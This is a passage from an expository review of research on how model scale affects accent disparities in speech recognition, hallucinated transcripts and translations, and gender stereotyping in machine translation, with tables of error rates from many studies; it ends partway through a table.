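The last column shows that large-v3 had fewer wrong and missing words than either smaller model, but it added 495 words that nobody had said, in 511 recordings. Ginjala and colleagues classified 43% of these as repetition, 48% as function words such as "the" and "of", and 9% as invented content. The transcript of one sentence, about an officer named Boyd, repeated the phrase "the 1st day of". For American and Canadian accents, inserted words were less than 1% of the words spoken.

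A few recordings could account for much of this. The settings allowed a transcript to run to 440 tokens (words or parts of words), so a single transcript stuck in a loop could contribute a large share of the 495 insertions. The 95% confidence interval for large-v3's Indian-accent error rate runs from 9.5% to 43.5%, which includes the rates for both smaller models. Large-v3 may therefore not be less accurate for Indian speakers in general, but it clearly fails in a worse way on some of their recordings. These results also don't show that the number of parameters is the cause, because large-v3 differs from medium in its training data and input format too.

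Qwen3 did better, with its error rate on Indian-accented speech falling from 11.1% in the smaller model to 7.8% in the larger one. The accent ratio fell from 2.72 to 1.82, partly because the larger model was slightly less accurate for Canadian speakers, the group the smaller model transcribed best. In the larger Granite model, the error rate for African accents rose from 10.0% to 16.1%, but Common Voice had only 51 such recordings.

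Ginjala and colleagues think these differences depend on how much a model compresses the audio into fewer vectors before passing it to the LLM decoder. Qwen3 compresses it lightly, Canary-Qwen moderately, and Granite heavily, using a component called a Q-former that summarises each stretch of audio. At around 2 billion parameters, their accent ratios were 1.82, 2.00 and 3.30 respectively, rising with the level of compression. A summary could plausibly lose the fine detail that separates one vowel from another in an unfamiliar accent.

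It is a reasonable hypothesis that the audio encoder matters more than the size of the language model, but three models from three companies, trained on different data, are too few to establish this. For ethnicity, Granite had a lower ratio than Qwen3 despite its heavier compression. Training one model with several levels of compression could test the hypothesis.

### Noise, silence and missing audio

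Real recordings have interruptions, so Ginjala and colleagues degraded their audio in four ways, each at three levels of severity. They added noise, added echo, inserted silence at a random point, or blanked out parts of the audio.

Blanking out 30% of the audio reduced the ethnicity ratio in all nine models, to between 36% and 79% of its original value. The ratio fell only as transcripts got much worse for everybody. The overall error rate on Fair-Speech rose from 4.7% to 33.9% for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B and from 11.5% to 57.8% for Whisper small, so the lower ratio is hardly an improvement in fairness.

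The same test produced a large number of inserted words:

| Model | Inserted words | Share that were repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 51,797 | 86% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 10,365 | 35% |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 10,187 | 49% to 57% |
| Granite-Speech-2B | 7,689 | 49% to 57% |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 4,552 | 30% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 1,353 | 3% |

Within the Whisper family, the largest model inserted a fifth as many words as the small one. The opposite happened on undamaged Indian-accented speech, so greater size did not always make Whisper insert more words. Wav2vec 2.0, which has no text-generating decoder, almost never got stuck in loops.

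Silence had the most uneven effects. When silence equaled 25% of a recording's original length, Whisper small's accent ratio rose from 3.23 to 15.0, because its error rate for African accents more than quadrupled while its rate for Canadian accents barely changed. With two or three times as much silence, the ratio returned almost to its original level. Ginjala and colleagues suggest that a little silence sets off loops for certain accents, but chance is at least as good an explanation because there were only 51 African-accented recordings.

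When the most silence was added, large-v3's error rate on Indian accents fell from 19.2% to 14.5%, while its rate for speakers from England rose from 7.7% to 30.4%, mostly because of inserted words. If Indian accents caused large-v3 to insert words, adding silence should not have moved the problem to speakers from England. It seems more likely that large-v3 makes rare, very long errors, and that small differences in the audio determine which recordings are affected.

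Noise had a more predictable effect on accents. Under moderate noise, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian-accented English but fell from 4.6% to 3.9% for Canadian speakers. The accent ratio rose from 1.82 to 2.96, so a model with fairly similar error rates across accents in quiet conditions may have a much larger gap in noisy ones.

### Why a gap can shrink while the ratio grows

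Between wav2vec 2.0 and Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, error rates fell by 80% for Black speakers and 89% for white speakers. As a result, the gap between the two groups shrank from 15.3 percentage points to 5.7, but the ratio of Black speakers' error rate to white speakers' rose from 1.58 to 3.03. The models also differ in design and training data, so scale alone may not explain these changes.

*Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Roll and Graham, 2025) found the same pattern within one model family, Whisper. Roll and Graham ran several sizes of the model on the Speech Accent Archive, in which people from around the world read the same English paragraph.

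| Whisper size | Parameters | Native WER | Non-native WER | Absolute gap (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 39 million | 3.6% | 11.9% | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| base | 74 million | 2.5% | 9.4% | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| small | 244 million | 1.3% | 5.6% | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| medium | 769 million | 1.0% | 4.6% | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| large | 1,550 million | 0.9% | 4.2% | 3.3 | 4.7 |

The gap in error rates between the groups shrank at every step, but the ratio between those rates grew. Roll and Graham emphasise the ratio and call the result a "scaling law of disparity".

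A little algebra shows when the two measures will move in opposite directions like this. Suppose that each group's error rate follows a power law in the number of parameters N:

native error = a · N^(−p)

non-native error = b · N^(−q)

A larger exponent means that errors fall faster. Dividing the second line by the first gives the ratio:

R = (b / a) · N^(p − q)

The ratio grows with N whenever p is larger than q, that is, whenever native speakers' errors fall by the larger percentage. The absolute gap is the second line minus the first, and its rate of change is

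d(gap)/dN = (p · native error − q · non-native error) / N

This is negative, so the gap shrinks, when R is greater than p / q. If p is also larger than q, the ratio R grows while the gap shrinks.

For Whisper, the tiny and large models give p ≈ 0.38 and q ≈ 0.28, so p / q is about 1.3. The ratio of the two error rates was already well above that threshold in the tiny model, at 3.3. If the same curves continued, a model with ten times the parameters of large would have error rates of about 0.4% and 2.2%. The gap would fall from 3.3 points to 1.8, and the ratio of the error rates would rise from 4.7 to 5.8.

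The gap can widen between groups that start out almost equal. With the same exponents and starting error rates of 10% and 11%, ten times the parameters would reduce the rates to 4.2% and 5.7%. Both groups would get better transcripts, but the gap would grow from 1 point to 1.5 because the ratio of the starting rates, 1.1, is below the threshold.

These curves are only approximate. They predict error rates of 1.8% and 7.1% for Whisper small, but the measured rates were 1.3% and 5.6%, so most of the improvement had come by that size. The native error rate is also so low that small changes in it shift the ratio a lot. Each speaker read a 69-word paragraph, so an error rate of 0.9% is less than one word per reading. If some of those errors come from slips by the reader or from spelling, larger models will not remove them, and the ratio will stop growing.

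For a non-native reader, Whisper tiny got about eight words of the paragraph wrong and large got about three, which is a real improvement regardless of how the ratio changed. The ratio matters more when people are competing and their transcripts are compared, as when an employer uses transcripts to screen job interviews, because a speaker's disadvantage then depends on how many errors are in everyone else's transcripts.

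In the same paper, Roll and Graham also compared average error rates across whole collections. These results are less clear because some collections had only native speakers and others only non-native speakers, so differences in recordings and tasks also affect the ratios between the groups' error rates. In Common Voice, most models did about equally well for native and non-native speakers. With NVIDIA's Canary-1B, the error rate was about 10% for people whose first language uses tone to distinguish words, such as Mandarin or Vietnamese, and about 5.5% for speakers of languages with stress, such as Spanish.

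### Dutch speech and spoken questions

The pattern extends beyond English. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) cites research by Feng and colleagues in which Dutch speech recognisers did worse for children, older adults and non-native speakers. Mojarad and Tang report that the same research, which also covered Mandarin, found that differences in pronunciation explained only a fraction of the bias. If so, collecting more examples of unfamiliar sounds would not remove the whole gap.

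Comparisons with human listeners may help explain why. Mojarad and Tang describe a 2026 experiment in which Whisper large-v3 and two other recognisers were more accurate than people on coherent sentences, but only about as accurate when the words were scrambled. The recognisers apparently benefit a lot from learned patterns of word order. Those patterns help less when a speaker's grammar differs from the training text, however clear the recording is.

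Many people now speak to assistants that answer directly, without showing a transcript. Shamsaie and Modarressi tested two such systems, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live, with 120 short texts, each followed by a comprehension question. They synthesised each text in 24 voices that varied in accent, age and gender.

| Accent | gpt-realtime-2 | gemini-3.1-flash-live |
|---|---|---|
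| General American | 93.8% correct | 94.6% correct |
| Indian | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Spanish | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Mandarin | 88.1% | 89.8% |

The absolute gaps between the best- and worst-served accents were 5.7 and 4.8 points for the two systems. Both systems gave wrong answers about 1.9 times as often for Mandarin-accented voices as for American ones, close to the error ratio of 1.8 between Black and white speakers in the 2020 study. Differences between age groups were smaller, at 3.2 and 2.5 points.

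Synthetic voices remove the problem of unequal recordings, but a synthesiser may exaggerate an accent or render it badly. Although Google's software produced all the voices, the gap also appeared in OpenAI's system, so it can't come only from a match between Google's voices and Google's assistant. Real speakers might still get different results. The test included no earlier versions of the systems, so it can't show whether the gap is shrinking.

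*Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun et al., October 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. It tested eight language models that accept speech and found that most were about equally good at transcription and question answering for different groups of speakers. The exception was DeSTA2.5, which lost the most accuracy on accented speech. However, the published scores for these tasks are averages over all the groups. An average of 95% could combine 97% for one accent with 93% for another, which would give the second group more than twice the error rate of the first.

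## Fabricated transcripts and translations

Fabrication, which researchers usually call hallucination, is fluent text with no basis in the audio or the source sentence. The words that Whisper large-v3 added when transcribing some Indian-accented recordings are an example. Scale could change how often fabrication happens, how plausible the invented text is, and how easily a reader can detect it. A larger model might fabricate less often but more plausibly, which would make the errors harder to detect.

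### Why a decoder writes words that nobody spoke

A decoder estimates the probability of each possible text given the audio. Bayes' rule divides this probability into parts:

p(text | audio) = p(text) · p(audio | text) / p(audio)

Here p(text) reflects how common the text is in the training transcripts, and p(audio | text) is the probability of this recording if those were the words. The hum of a refrigerator is equally probable whatever the words might be, so p(audio | text) equals p(audio) for every text. The two cancel, which leaves

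p(text | audio) = p(text)

The most probable output is then whatever was most common in training. It will be blank only if the training data often paired such sounds with no text.

If this is right, larger models trained on more data should fabricate less often, because they can make out words in recordings that smaller models can't. But their fabrications should also sound more like something a person would say, because they estimate p(text) better.

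In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues gave Whisper large-v3 301,317 recordings without speech, including animal noises, household sounds, artificial noise and silence. The model produced text for 40.3% of them. About a quarter of these outputs were "thank you" and another tenth were "thanks for watching". Others were credits for volunteer subtitlers. Barański and colleagues trace such phrases to the video subtitles in Whisper's training data.

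The sounds had some influence on the fabricated text, since about one output in 200 was "meow". But when the researchers cut or extended 200 of the recordings, fewer than a third of the fabrications matched the text from the original recording. Length also affected how often Whisper fabricated text, which it did for 11.6% of 10-second clips and 62.3% of 30-second ones.

Whisper also fabricated text when the recording contained speech. The researchers took 80 clips that Whisper transcribed perfectly and added other sounds before or after the speech. One second of extra sound caused a detectable fabrication in 0.3% of cases, and 30 seconds did so in 44.5%. A wider beam search made the problem worse, as it does in translation. Raising the beam size from 1 to 5 increased the rate from 19.5% to 28.2% and roughly doubled the share of these fabrications that contained known stock phrases. This fits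 the Bayes argument, because a wider search finds outputs with higher probability.

A model that transcribes speech accurately can still fabricate text. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) measured a character error rate of 7.5% for Whisper large-v3 on a typical language among the 58 tested, but found that the model outputs sentences for audio without speech.

A CTC model does not use what it has already written, so it has much less opportunity to complete a familiar phrase. When someone in a home recording said "ripped ocean jumper", Whisper large-v3 wrote "Thank you." A CTC model would more likely have produced misspelled fragments of the three words.

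That example comes from *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025), which tested 20 recognisers and used an LLM, GPT-4o mini, to judge whether each transcript contained a fabrication. Two CTC models, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, had the fewest fabrications relative to word errors. On home recordings, HuBERT had a word error rate (WER) of 58.5% and fabricated in 14.3% of transcripts, while Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 32.4% and fabricated in 15.8%.

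On meetings, however, the judge found fabrications in 29.5% of HuBERT's transcripts and 10.1% of Whisper's. It also found them in every HuBERT transcript of a set of recordings altered to mislead recognisers. The judge was told to count any major change of meaning as fabrication, so it probably counted a lot of garbled text. The difference in design is therefore a better reason than these rates to expect CTC models to fabricate less fluently.

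CTC models can also produce text unrelated to the audio. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) bypassed parts of the encoders in a CTC model and a transducer. Bypassing the final block made the output diverge on nearly every recording, while bypassing the middle blocks had little effect. They describe this dependence on the final block as a precondition for fabrication, but not its complete cause.

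### Pauses in real conversations

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (*Careless Whisper*, 2024) looked for fabrications in transcripts of interviews with 437 Americans, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and makes speech slow and halting. The researchers ran 13,140 short audio segments through OpenAI's Whisper service twice in the spring of 2023. Because Whisper's fabrications tended to change between runs, they looked for segments where the two transcripts differed and contained extra words, then checked those by hand.

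One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper added a recipe involving softened butter and a mixing bowl in the first run, and instructions for an egg wash in the second. Comparing the two runs misses any fabrication that was the same in both, so the count is probably too low.

Fabrications appeared in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Of the 312 fabricated transcripts from the two runs, 38% contained something the researchers considered harmful. Of the 312, 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or a stereotype, 13% contained a made-up name, relationship or illness, and 8% imitated a figure of authority, for example by thanking viewers or sending them to a website. When one speaker described calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, Whisper added a blood-soaked stroller.

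The fabrication rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group. Pauses probably explain some of the difference, but not all of it. For speakers with aphasia, 41% of the audio had no detectable voice, compared with 15% for the control group. In the researchers' statistical model, a gap of 26 percentage points multiplied the odds of fabrication by about 1.3. Aphasia itself multiplied the odds by another 1.4 or so, although that estimate was only weakly significant.

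In December 2023, after an update to Whisper, only 12 of the 187 segments still produced fabrications. About two thirds of the 187 had done so in both earlier runs, so chance alone can't explain the drop. However, the segments were chosen because the old version had failed on them. Rerunning a random sample of 250 segments produced one new fabrication, which is too few to give a reliable overall rate.

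Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable fabrications when they ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI. They concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. The comparison favoured the other companies, because their systems might fail on different segments.

*HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) later found fabrication more widely, in all seven recognisers it tested, including three from NVIDIA. It ran them on recordings of companies' earnings calls and selected 3,611 clips on which the transcripts disagreed strongly. Paid annotators listened to each clip and marked any words that had no phonetic match in the audio. The systems fabricated at rates between 21.4% and 43.8%, far higher than in ordinary use because the clips were chosen to be difficult.

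The fabrications were also similar across systems. On average, a system's ten most common phrases made up 55% of its marked text, and "okay" and "thank you" appeared in every system's list. For Parakeet, a transducer, the figure was 83%. Fabrication therefore doesn't require a large decoder like Whisper's, though a transducer's output, unlike a CTC model's, does depend on the text already written.

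### Larger models and unfamiliar recordings

Whisper's versions differ in parameter count, so comparing them can test whether this affects fabrication. The table gives the share of transcripts that Atwany and colleagues' LLM judge labelled as fabricated.

| Whisper version | Parameters | Clean audiobooks | Mock medical consultations | Meetings | Home recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 39 million | 1.7% | 16.8% | 26.3% | 41.9% |
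| medium | 769 million | 0.4% | 6.2% | 12.2% | 16.2% |
| large | 1,550 million | 0.1% | 5.7% | 12.9% | 15.8% |
| large-v3 | 1,550 million | 0.3% | 4.5% | 10.1% | 15.8% |

Medium has about 20 times as many parameters as tiny and learned from the same audio. Its failure rates were 54% to 76% lower, so the additional parameters and computation prevented many of the failures. Doubling the parameters again, from medium to the first large, changed the rates by less than the margin of error for samples of 1,000 recordings from each collection. Large-v3 had the same rate on home recordings as the first large, despite its much larger training set.

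Large-v3 did better on the HALAS clips, fabricating text on 23.8% of them, compared with 43.8% for large-v2. The two versions are the same size, so the improvement must come from other differences between them.

Atwany and colleagues also found that fabrication increased with distribution shift. They took clean audiobooks as the starting point and measured how far each other collection differed from them inside the model:

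shift = (1/L) · Σ ‖average activations on audiobooks − average activations on the other collection‖²

The sum runs over the model's L layers, and the activations are the numbers each layer computes from the audio. The correlation between this distance and the rise in the fabrication rate was 0.91, slightly stronger than the correlation for word errors. This supports the idea that fabrication depends on how well the training data prepare a model for a recording. But the formula measures distance from audiobooks, not from Whisper's training data. Some of the distant collections are also noisy or hard to hear, so the correlation may reflect difficult audio as well as unfamiliar audio.

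The LLM judge adds further uncertainty. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 71% of a set of poor transcripts, and the judge, GPT-4o mini, agreed with one of them on 60%. On the HALAS test clips, the same LLM compared large-v3's output with the correct transcripts. It flagged 63% of the transcripts in which human annotators found a fabrication, but only 30% of the transcripts it flagged contained one. A judge with those results would flag about 2.1 times as many transcripts as actually contain fabrications (0.63 / 0.30). The comparison between Whisper sizes is more reliable than the rates themselves if the judge made similar mistakes for each size.

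Recent recognisers with LLM decoders fabricate text much less often on benchmarks. In *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026), Qwen3-ASR-1.7B and several other models fabricated text on 0.014% of English recordings, or about one in 7,000. Because so many models had the same rate, each probably failed on only one or two recordings. *NIM4-ASR* (2026) reports a rate of 0.002% on Mandarin for a system whose training included added noise and reinforcement learning.

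These figures are not directly comparable with the 1.4% in the interviews, because the recordings and counting methods differ. The rates rise when the speech is less like a standard benchmark. Qwen3-Omni had the lowest English rate of the existing models, 0.007%, but its rate on recordings that mix languages was 1.778%, the highest of any model in the comparison.

Some current commercial systems fail on difficult audio by leaving words out. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven live dictation systems. On whispered English from one speaker, Zoom's system and two from AssemblyAI omitted 26% to 28% of the words, while seven others omitted at most 3%. On whispered speech from 107 other people, the same three systems and a self-hosted copy of Qwen3-ASR omitted between 7% and 31% of the words, while six others omitted under 2%.

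Much of Qwen's loss came from separate software that decides whether audio contains speech. Such software can prevent fabrication by keeping silence from reaching the recogniser, but it may also discard quiet speech. A low fabrication rate should therefore be read alongside the omission rate. Omissions don't attribute false words to a speaker, but readers may not notice them.

### More convincing mistakes

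Chen and colleagues directly tested the plausibility of output from all seven sizes of OWLS by giving them speech in Thai, Vietnamese and Afrikaans with the language set to English. A separate language model calculated the perplexity of the resulting English (lower is more natural), and 13 volunteers rated how much sense it made from 1 to 5. The last column shows what each model wrote for an Afrikaans sentence meaning that all citizens of Vatican City are Roman Catholic.

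| Parameters | Perplexity | Human rating | Output for the Afrikaans sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 billion | 1,338 | 1.9 | Alabarkers fan diva |
| 0.5 billion | 728 | 4.1 | Alabama cares for the development of the reservation. |
| 1 billion | 559 | 3.5 | allebergers van the valley |
| 2 billion | 491 | 3.6 | Alabama kerrs fan the game. |
| 4 billion | 436 | 3.8 | Alabama, Cars, Fan, Diva. |
| 9 billion | 372 | 4.8 | All the birds catch the worm. |
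| 18 billion | 429 | 4.4 | All the workers found the vat. |

The smallest model and the 9-billion-parameter model both produced false sentences, equally false, but only the smallest model's looks like a mistake. Perplexity fell steadily up to 9 billion parameters. The human ratings are less regular, since the second-smallest model scored 4.1 and the next three scored lower. With only 13 raters, some of this variation may be chance. The researchers removed any recording whose outputs averaged a rating below 3 across all the models, so the ratings are higher than they would be for unselected output.

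Unlike "thanks for watching", these outputs follow the sound of the speech. The Afrikaans sentence begins "Alle burgers", and the 9-billion-parameter model wrote "All the birds". The model's knowledge of English turned the sounds into an English sentence. The HALAS annotators would probably have classed some of this as mishearing instead of fabrication. The experiment still supports the second prediction of the Bayes argument, that a model with a better estimate of p(text) makes errors that read more naturally.

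The experiment forced these errors by setting the wrong language, so it does not measure how often they happen in practice. Plenty of training data for a language protected the models against this mistake, because they ignored the wrong setting and transcribed the original language.

Plausible errors are not always more harmful. On the earnings calls, large-v3 fabricated less often than large-v2, and its fabrications were usually less serious. Barański and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to grade them. It rated more than 38% of large-v2's fabrications as severe, meaning that they changed or contradicted what the speaker meant. Large-v3 mostly added minor words, although more than a quarter of its fabrications were still rated severe.

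### Fabricated translations

A translation decoder can stop following the source sentence in the same way, and the evidence on whether scale reduces this failure is mixed. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) studied three sizes of M2M-100, which translates between 100 languages, and a smaller model called SMaLL100. SMaLL100 was made by distillation, which means it was trained to imitate a larger model, the 12-billion-parameter M2M-100.

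In the first experiment, the researchers made small changes to English sentences, such as a spelling mistake, a wrong capital letter or a common word added at the beginning. They counted a fabrication when a model translated the original reasonably well but the altered version extremely poorly. In the second, they left the text unaltered and used software to detect translations that were repetitive or largely unrelated to the source. The table gives the average rates.

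| Model | Parameters | Altered text, low-resource languages | Altered text, mid-resource languages | Unaltered text, low-resource languages | Unaltered text, mid-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M small | 418 million | 0.261% | 0.140% | 15.20% | 0.254% |
| M2M medium | 1.2 billion | 0.083% | 0.035% | 12.53% | 0.110% |
| M2M large | 12 billion | 0.296% | 0.017% | 11.22% | 0.034% |
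| SMaLL100 | 330 million | 0.213% | 0.009% | 2.352% | 0.055% |

On altered text in low-resource languages, the largest M2M model fabricated translations at least as often as the smallest. The rates are so low that a few translations in one language could change the models' ranking. In Asturian, for example, the largest model fabricated many more translations than the smallest. For languages with more training data, the rate fell with each increase in model size.

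With about 29 times the parameters, M2M's fabrication rate on unaltered text fell by 87% for mid-resource languages but by only 26% for low-resource ones, where fabrication was most common. The 26% may be misleading because a few languages with very high rates dominate the average. As model size increased, the median rate for low-resource languages fell from 2.86% to 1.42%, then rose to 2.19%.

The results also depend on which languages are tested. In a test on medical and COVID-19 texts with a smaller set of languages, the fabrication rate for low-resource languages fell from 6.3% in the smallest M2M to 0.6% in the largest, so adding parameters can help these languages. Guerreiro and colleagues found the highest rates for language pairs with little or no training data, such as Romanian to Armenian. On two such pairs, the 1.2-billion-parameter M2M fabricated nearly half its translations.

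SMaLL100 had the fewest parameters, but on unaltered text in low-resource languages it fabricated about a fifth as often as its 12-billion-parameter teacher. It also fabricated less often than the teacher on altered text in both low- and mid-resource languages, but slightly more often on unaltered text in mid-resource languages.

The researchers suggest two explanations. SMaLL100 was trained on equal amounts of data for every language pair, so the common pairs did not dominate. Its decoder also has 3 layers instead of 12, while its encoder is as deep as those of the M2M models. A weaker decoder may have to rely more on the encoded source sentence, and measurements of the source's influence on SMaLL100's output support this. But a translation can depend on the source and still be wrong, so SMaLL100's translations were not necessarily better overall.

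On the HALAS clips, Whisper turbo, which has a cut-down decoder, fabricated more often than large-v3 (29.4% compared with 23.8%), so the speech results don't clearly support the idea that a shallow decoder is enough. SMaLL100's balanced training data may therefore have contributed more to its success than its shallow decoder did, although no experiment has varied the two separately in that model.

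Distillation can also pass on a teacher model's faults. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) found that small models usually fabricated less when trained on several of the teacher's translations of each sentence instead of one. But for English to Bambara, where the teacher was particularly poor, training on ten translations led to more fabrications than training on one.

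Some invented translations came directly from the training data. In Tamil, more than one in eight fabrications contained toxic language. Different M2M models repeated the same toxic text for unrelated source sentences, and SMaLL100 exactly copied toxic text produced by its teacher model. Guerreiro and colleagues found identical sentences in the web data used to train the M2M models. Larger models did not necessarily produce less of this text. The Bayes argument would predict this lack of improvement for a phrase that is common in the data.

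LLM translators fail somewhat differently. In March 2023, ChatGPT rarely got stuck in loops, but it sometimes translated into the wrong language, added text or returned a statement that translation was impossible. Repeating the request usually fixed the problem. However, *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) found a substantial number of loops in the LLM it studied. Of 2,178 English sentences that caused fabrications when translated into Chinese, at most 19 also did so in any one other target language tested, so the English sentences alone are unlikely to be the cause.

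More recent results show that rare languages are still a serious problem. *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025) tested five LLMs on translation between Bangla and Sylheti, a related language of Bangladesh and India. Human annotators found fabricated or inconsistent content in about 15% to 17% of translations. Prompts with information about Sylheti reduced this to between 12.6% and 13.8%. These figures include translations that were inconsistent but not fabricated.

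*Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) found worse failures in translation into English from Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages. When translating a set of medical conversations, an LLM in many cases fabricated its entire output. Many fabrications had religious themes, possibly because much of the available writing in these languages is religious. Others included racist or sexist content and misinformation. The researchers describe their error analysis as preliminary and give no overall rate, but the examples show that capable LLMs can still produce confident-sounding English from languages they can barely translate.

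### What readers and software can detect

The number of fabrications that mislead someone depends on both frequency and detection:

undetected rate = fabrication rate × (1 − share that readers detect)

On clean audiobooks, the fabrication rate fell from 1.7% in Whisper tiny to 0.3% in large-v3. This drop alone does not establish that transcripts have become safer, because the larger model's fabrications may be harder to notice. If, hypothetically, readers caught 90% of the smaller model's fabrications because most were garbled, but only 40% of the larger model's, the undetected rates would be 0.17% and 0.18%.

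Koenecke and colleagues argue that readers can often correct an ordinary mishearing, for example by guessing that "orchestra violence" should be "orchestra violins". An invented sentence gives no such clue, so a reader may attribute it to the speaker. This argument is plausible, especially for the recipe that followed the peanut butter, but they did not test it on readers.

Simple software checks also have trouble detecting fluent fabrications. In the HALAS recordings, perplexity did not reliably separate fabricated transcripts from sound ones, because many fabrications were short and natural. Word error rate was unreliable too, since it was as low as 6.25% for some transcripts with a fabrication. Short additions such as "okay" are particularly hard to identify because people do say them on earnings calls.

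The best detector in that study used numbers from inside Whisper's decoder and did not need a correct transcript. It found 58.5% of large-v3's fabrications, and 53.9% of its warnings were correct. It did better than GPT-4o mini, which was given the correct transcript. The clips were unusually difficult, so the detector might do better on ordinary recordings.

Larger LLMs are not always better at detecting hallucinations in translations. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 usually did much better than the 8-billion-parameter version, but that the larger Mixtral model was consistently worse than the smaller one.

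There is little evidence about how well human readers can detect fabricated text. The OWLS volunteers judged whether sentences made sense, not whether they matched a recording, and the HALAS annotators could listen to the audio, which someone with only a transcript can't do. Readers of a translation often can't check it even when they have the source, because people mostly use translation for languages they don't know.

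## Gender stereotypes in translation

An English sentence about a doctor often leaves the doctor's gender open, but Spanish, Italian and German usually require a choice, such as Spanish "el doctor" for a man or "la doctora" for a woman. A translation system can take the gender from another word in the sentence, such as a pronoun. Without such a cue, it uses a default that mostly reflects how often each form occurred in its training data. Wrong defaults affect the people a text describes, unlike differences in speech recognition accuracy between men and women, which affect the speakers.

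If the English calls the doctor "she" and the Spanish has "el doctor", the translation is wrong. If the English has no cue, either form could be right, and accuracy has no meaning. The default matters in both cases, because a cue has to outweigh it:

odds of feminine form = odds for the profession alone × strength of the cue

If a model by default gives the feminine form of "mechanic" a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, the word "she" must raise those odds more than ninefold for the feminine form to become the likelier one. A system can translate more references to women correctly by weakening this default or by responding more strongly to pronouns. Making the model larger should help mainly with pronouns, because human translators generally follow them, and should do little about a default learned from lopsided data, like the "he" in the earlier Finnish example.

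### The doctor and the nurse

The standard test is WinoMT, which Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019) introduced in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*. One of its sentences is "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation." The word "her" refers to the doctor, so a Spanish translation should begin "La doctora". A biased system writes "el doctor" and "la enfermera", making the doctor a man and the nurse a woman. The English doesn't specify the nurse's gender, and the test scores only the doctor's.

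WinoMT has 3,888 such sentences. They are split almost equally between men and women, and between roles that fit American employment statistics and roles that go against them. Software matches each English profession to its translation and identifies the gender from the article or the word ending. In a sample, the software's labels agreed with native speakers' labels 87% of the time, while the speakers agreed with each other 90% of the time.

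In 2019, Stanovsky and colleagues tested four commercial translators and two academic models on up to eight target languages. Even the most accurate system for a language often did little better than guessing. Google Translate got 53.1% of the genders right in Spanish and 39.6% in Italian. When the researchers added "pretty" before the women's professions and "handsome" before the men's, Google's Spanish score rose to 63.5%, because the stereotypes attached to the adjectives partly offset those attached to the professions.

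Five years later, Sant, Escolano and colleagues ran the same test on Google Translate and several other systems (*The power of Prompts*, 2024). In the table, the gender gap is the score for men minus the score for women, and the stereotype gap is the score for typical roles minus the score for atypical ones.

| System, English to Spanish | Correct gender | Gender gap (points) | Stereotype gap (points) |
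|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate, 2019 | 53.1% | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Google Translate, 2024 | 70.9% | 2.2 | 24.3 |
| NLLB-200, 1.3 billion parameters | 67.2% | 5.1 | 33.9 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 53.1% | 23.6 | 33.1 |
| Llama 2 chat version, 7 billion | 53.3% | 23.7 | 32.0 |

Google Translate became about as accurate for women as for men overall, but it still did much better with female nurses and male doctors than with male nurses and female doctors. This stereotype gap stayed roughly flat, since its 3-point change could be chance in a test of this size. The narrowing of the gender gap can't simply be credited to scale, because Google had been working on the problem directly, and by 2019 it sometimes let users choose between a masculine and a feminine translation.

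Llama 2 scored about the same as Google Translate had in 2019, although it had more than five times as many parameters as NLLB-200, an encoder-decoder system built for translation. NLLB-200 was trained on human translations and Llama 2 mostly on ordinary English text, so the comparison shows only that a large parameter count is not enough.

### Swapping "he" and "she"

A system can score well on WinoMT without using the pronoun at all. If it always makes librarians women and mechanics men, it gets every typical role right and every atypical one wrong, for an accuracy of 50%. To catch this, Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, paired sentences that differ only in the pronoun, such as these:

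- The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books.
- The analyst consulted with the librarian because he knows a lot about books.

An Italian translation needs "la bibliotecaria" in the first and "il bibliotecario" in the second. The pair counts as a success only if both are right:

minimal-pair accuracy = pairs with both translations correct / all pairs

A system that relies only on stereotypes scores zero. One that picked each gender by tossing a coin would score about 25%.

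*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, March 2026) used this measure to compare three stages of one LLM translating from English into Italian. The first was Llama 2. The second, TowerBase, is Llama 2 after further pretraining on text that included translations. The third, TowerInstruct, is TowerBase after instruction tuning on example translation tasks with their answers. To measure the default, the researchers replaced "he" and "she" with "they" and calculated the share of masculine forms among translations with a recognisable gender. The table also includes three encoder-decoder systems from their 2025 study, for which they did not measure a default.

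| Model | Minimal-pair accuracy | Men translated correctly | Women translated correctly | Masculine default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 13.1% | 80.8% | 23.3% | 85.3% |
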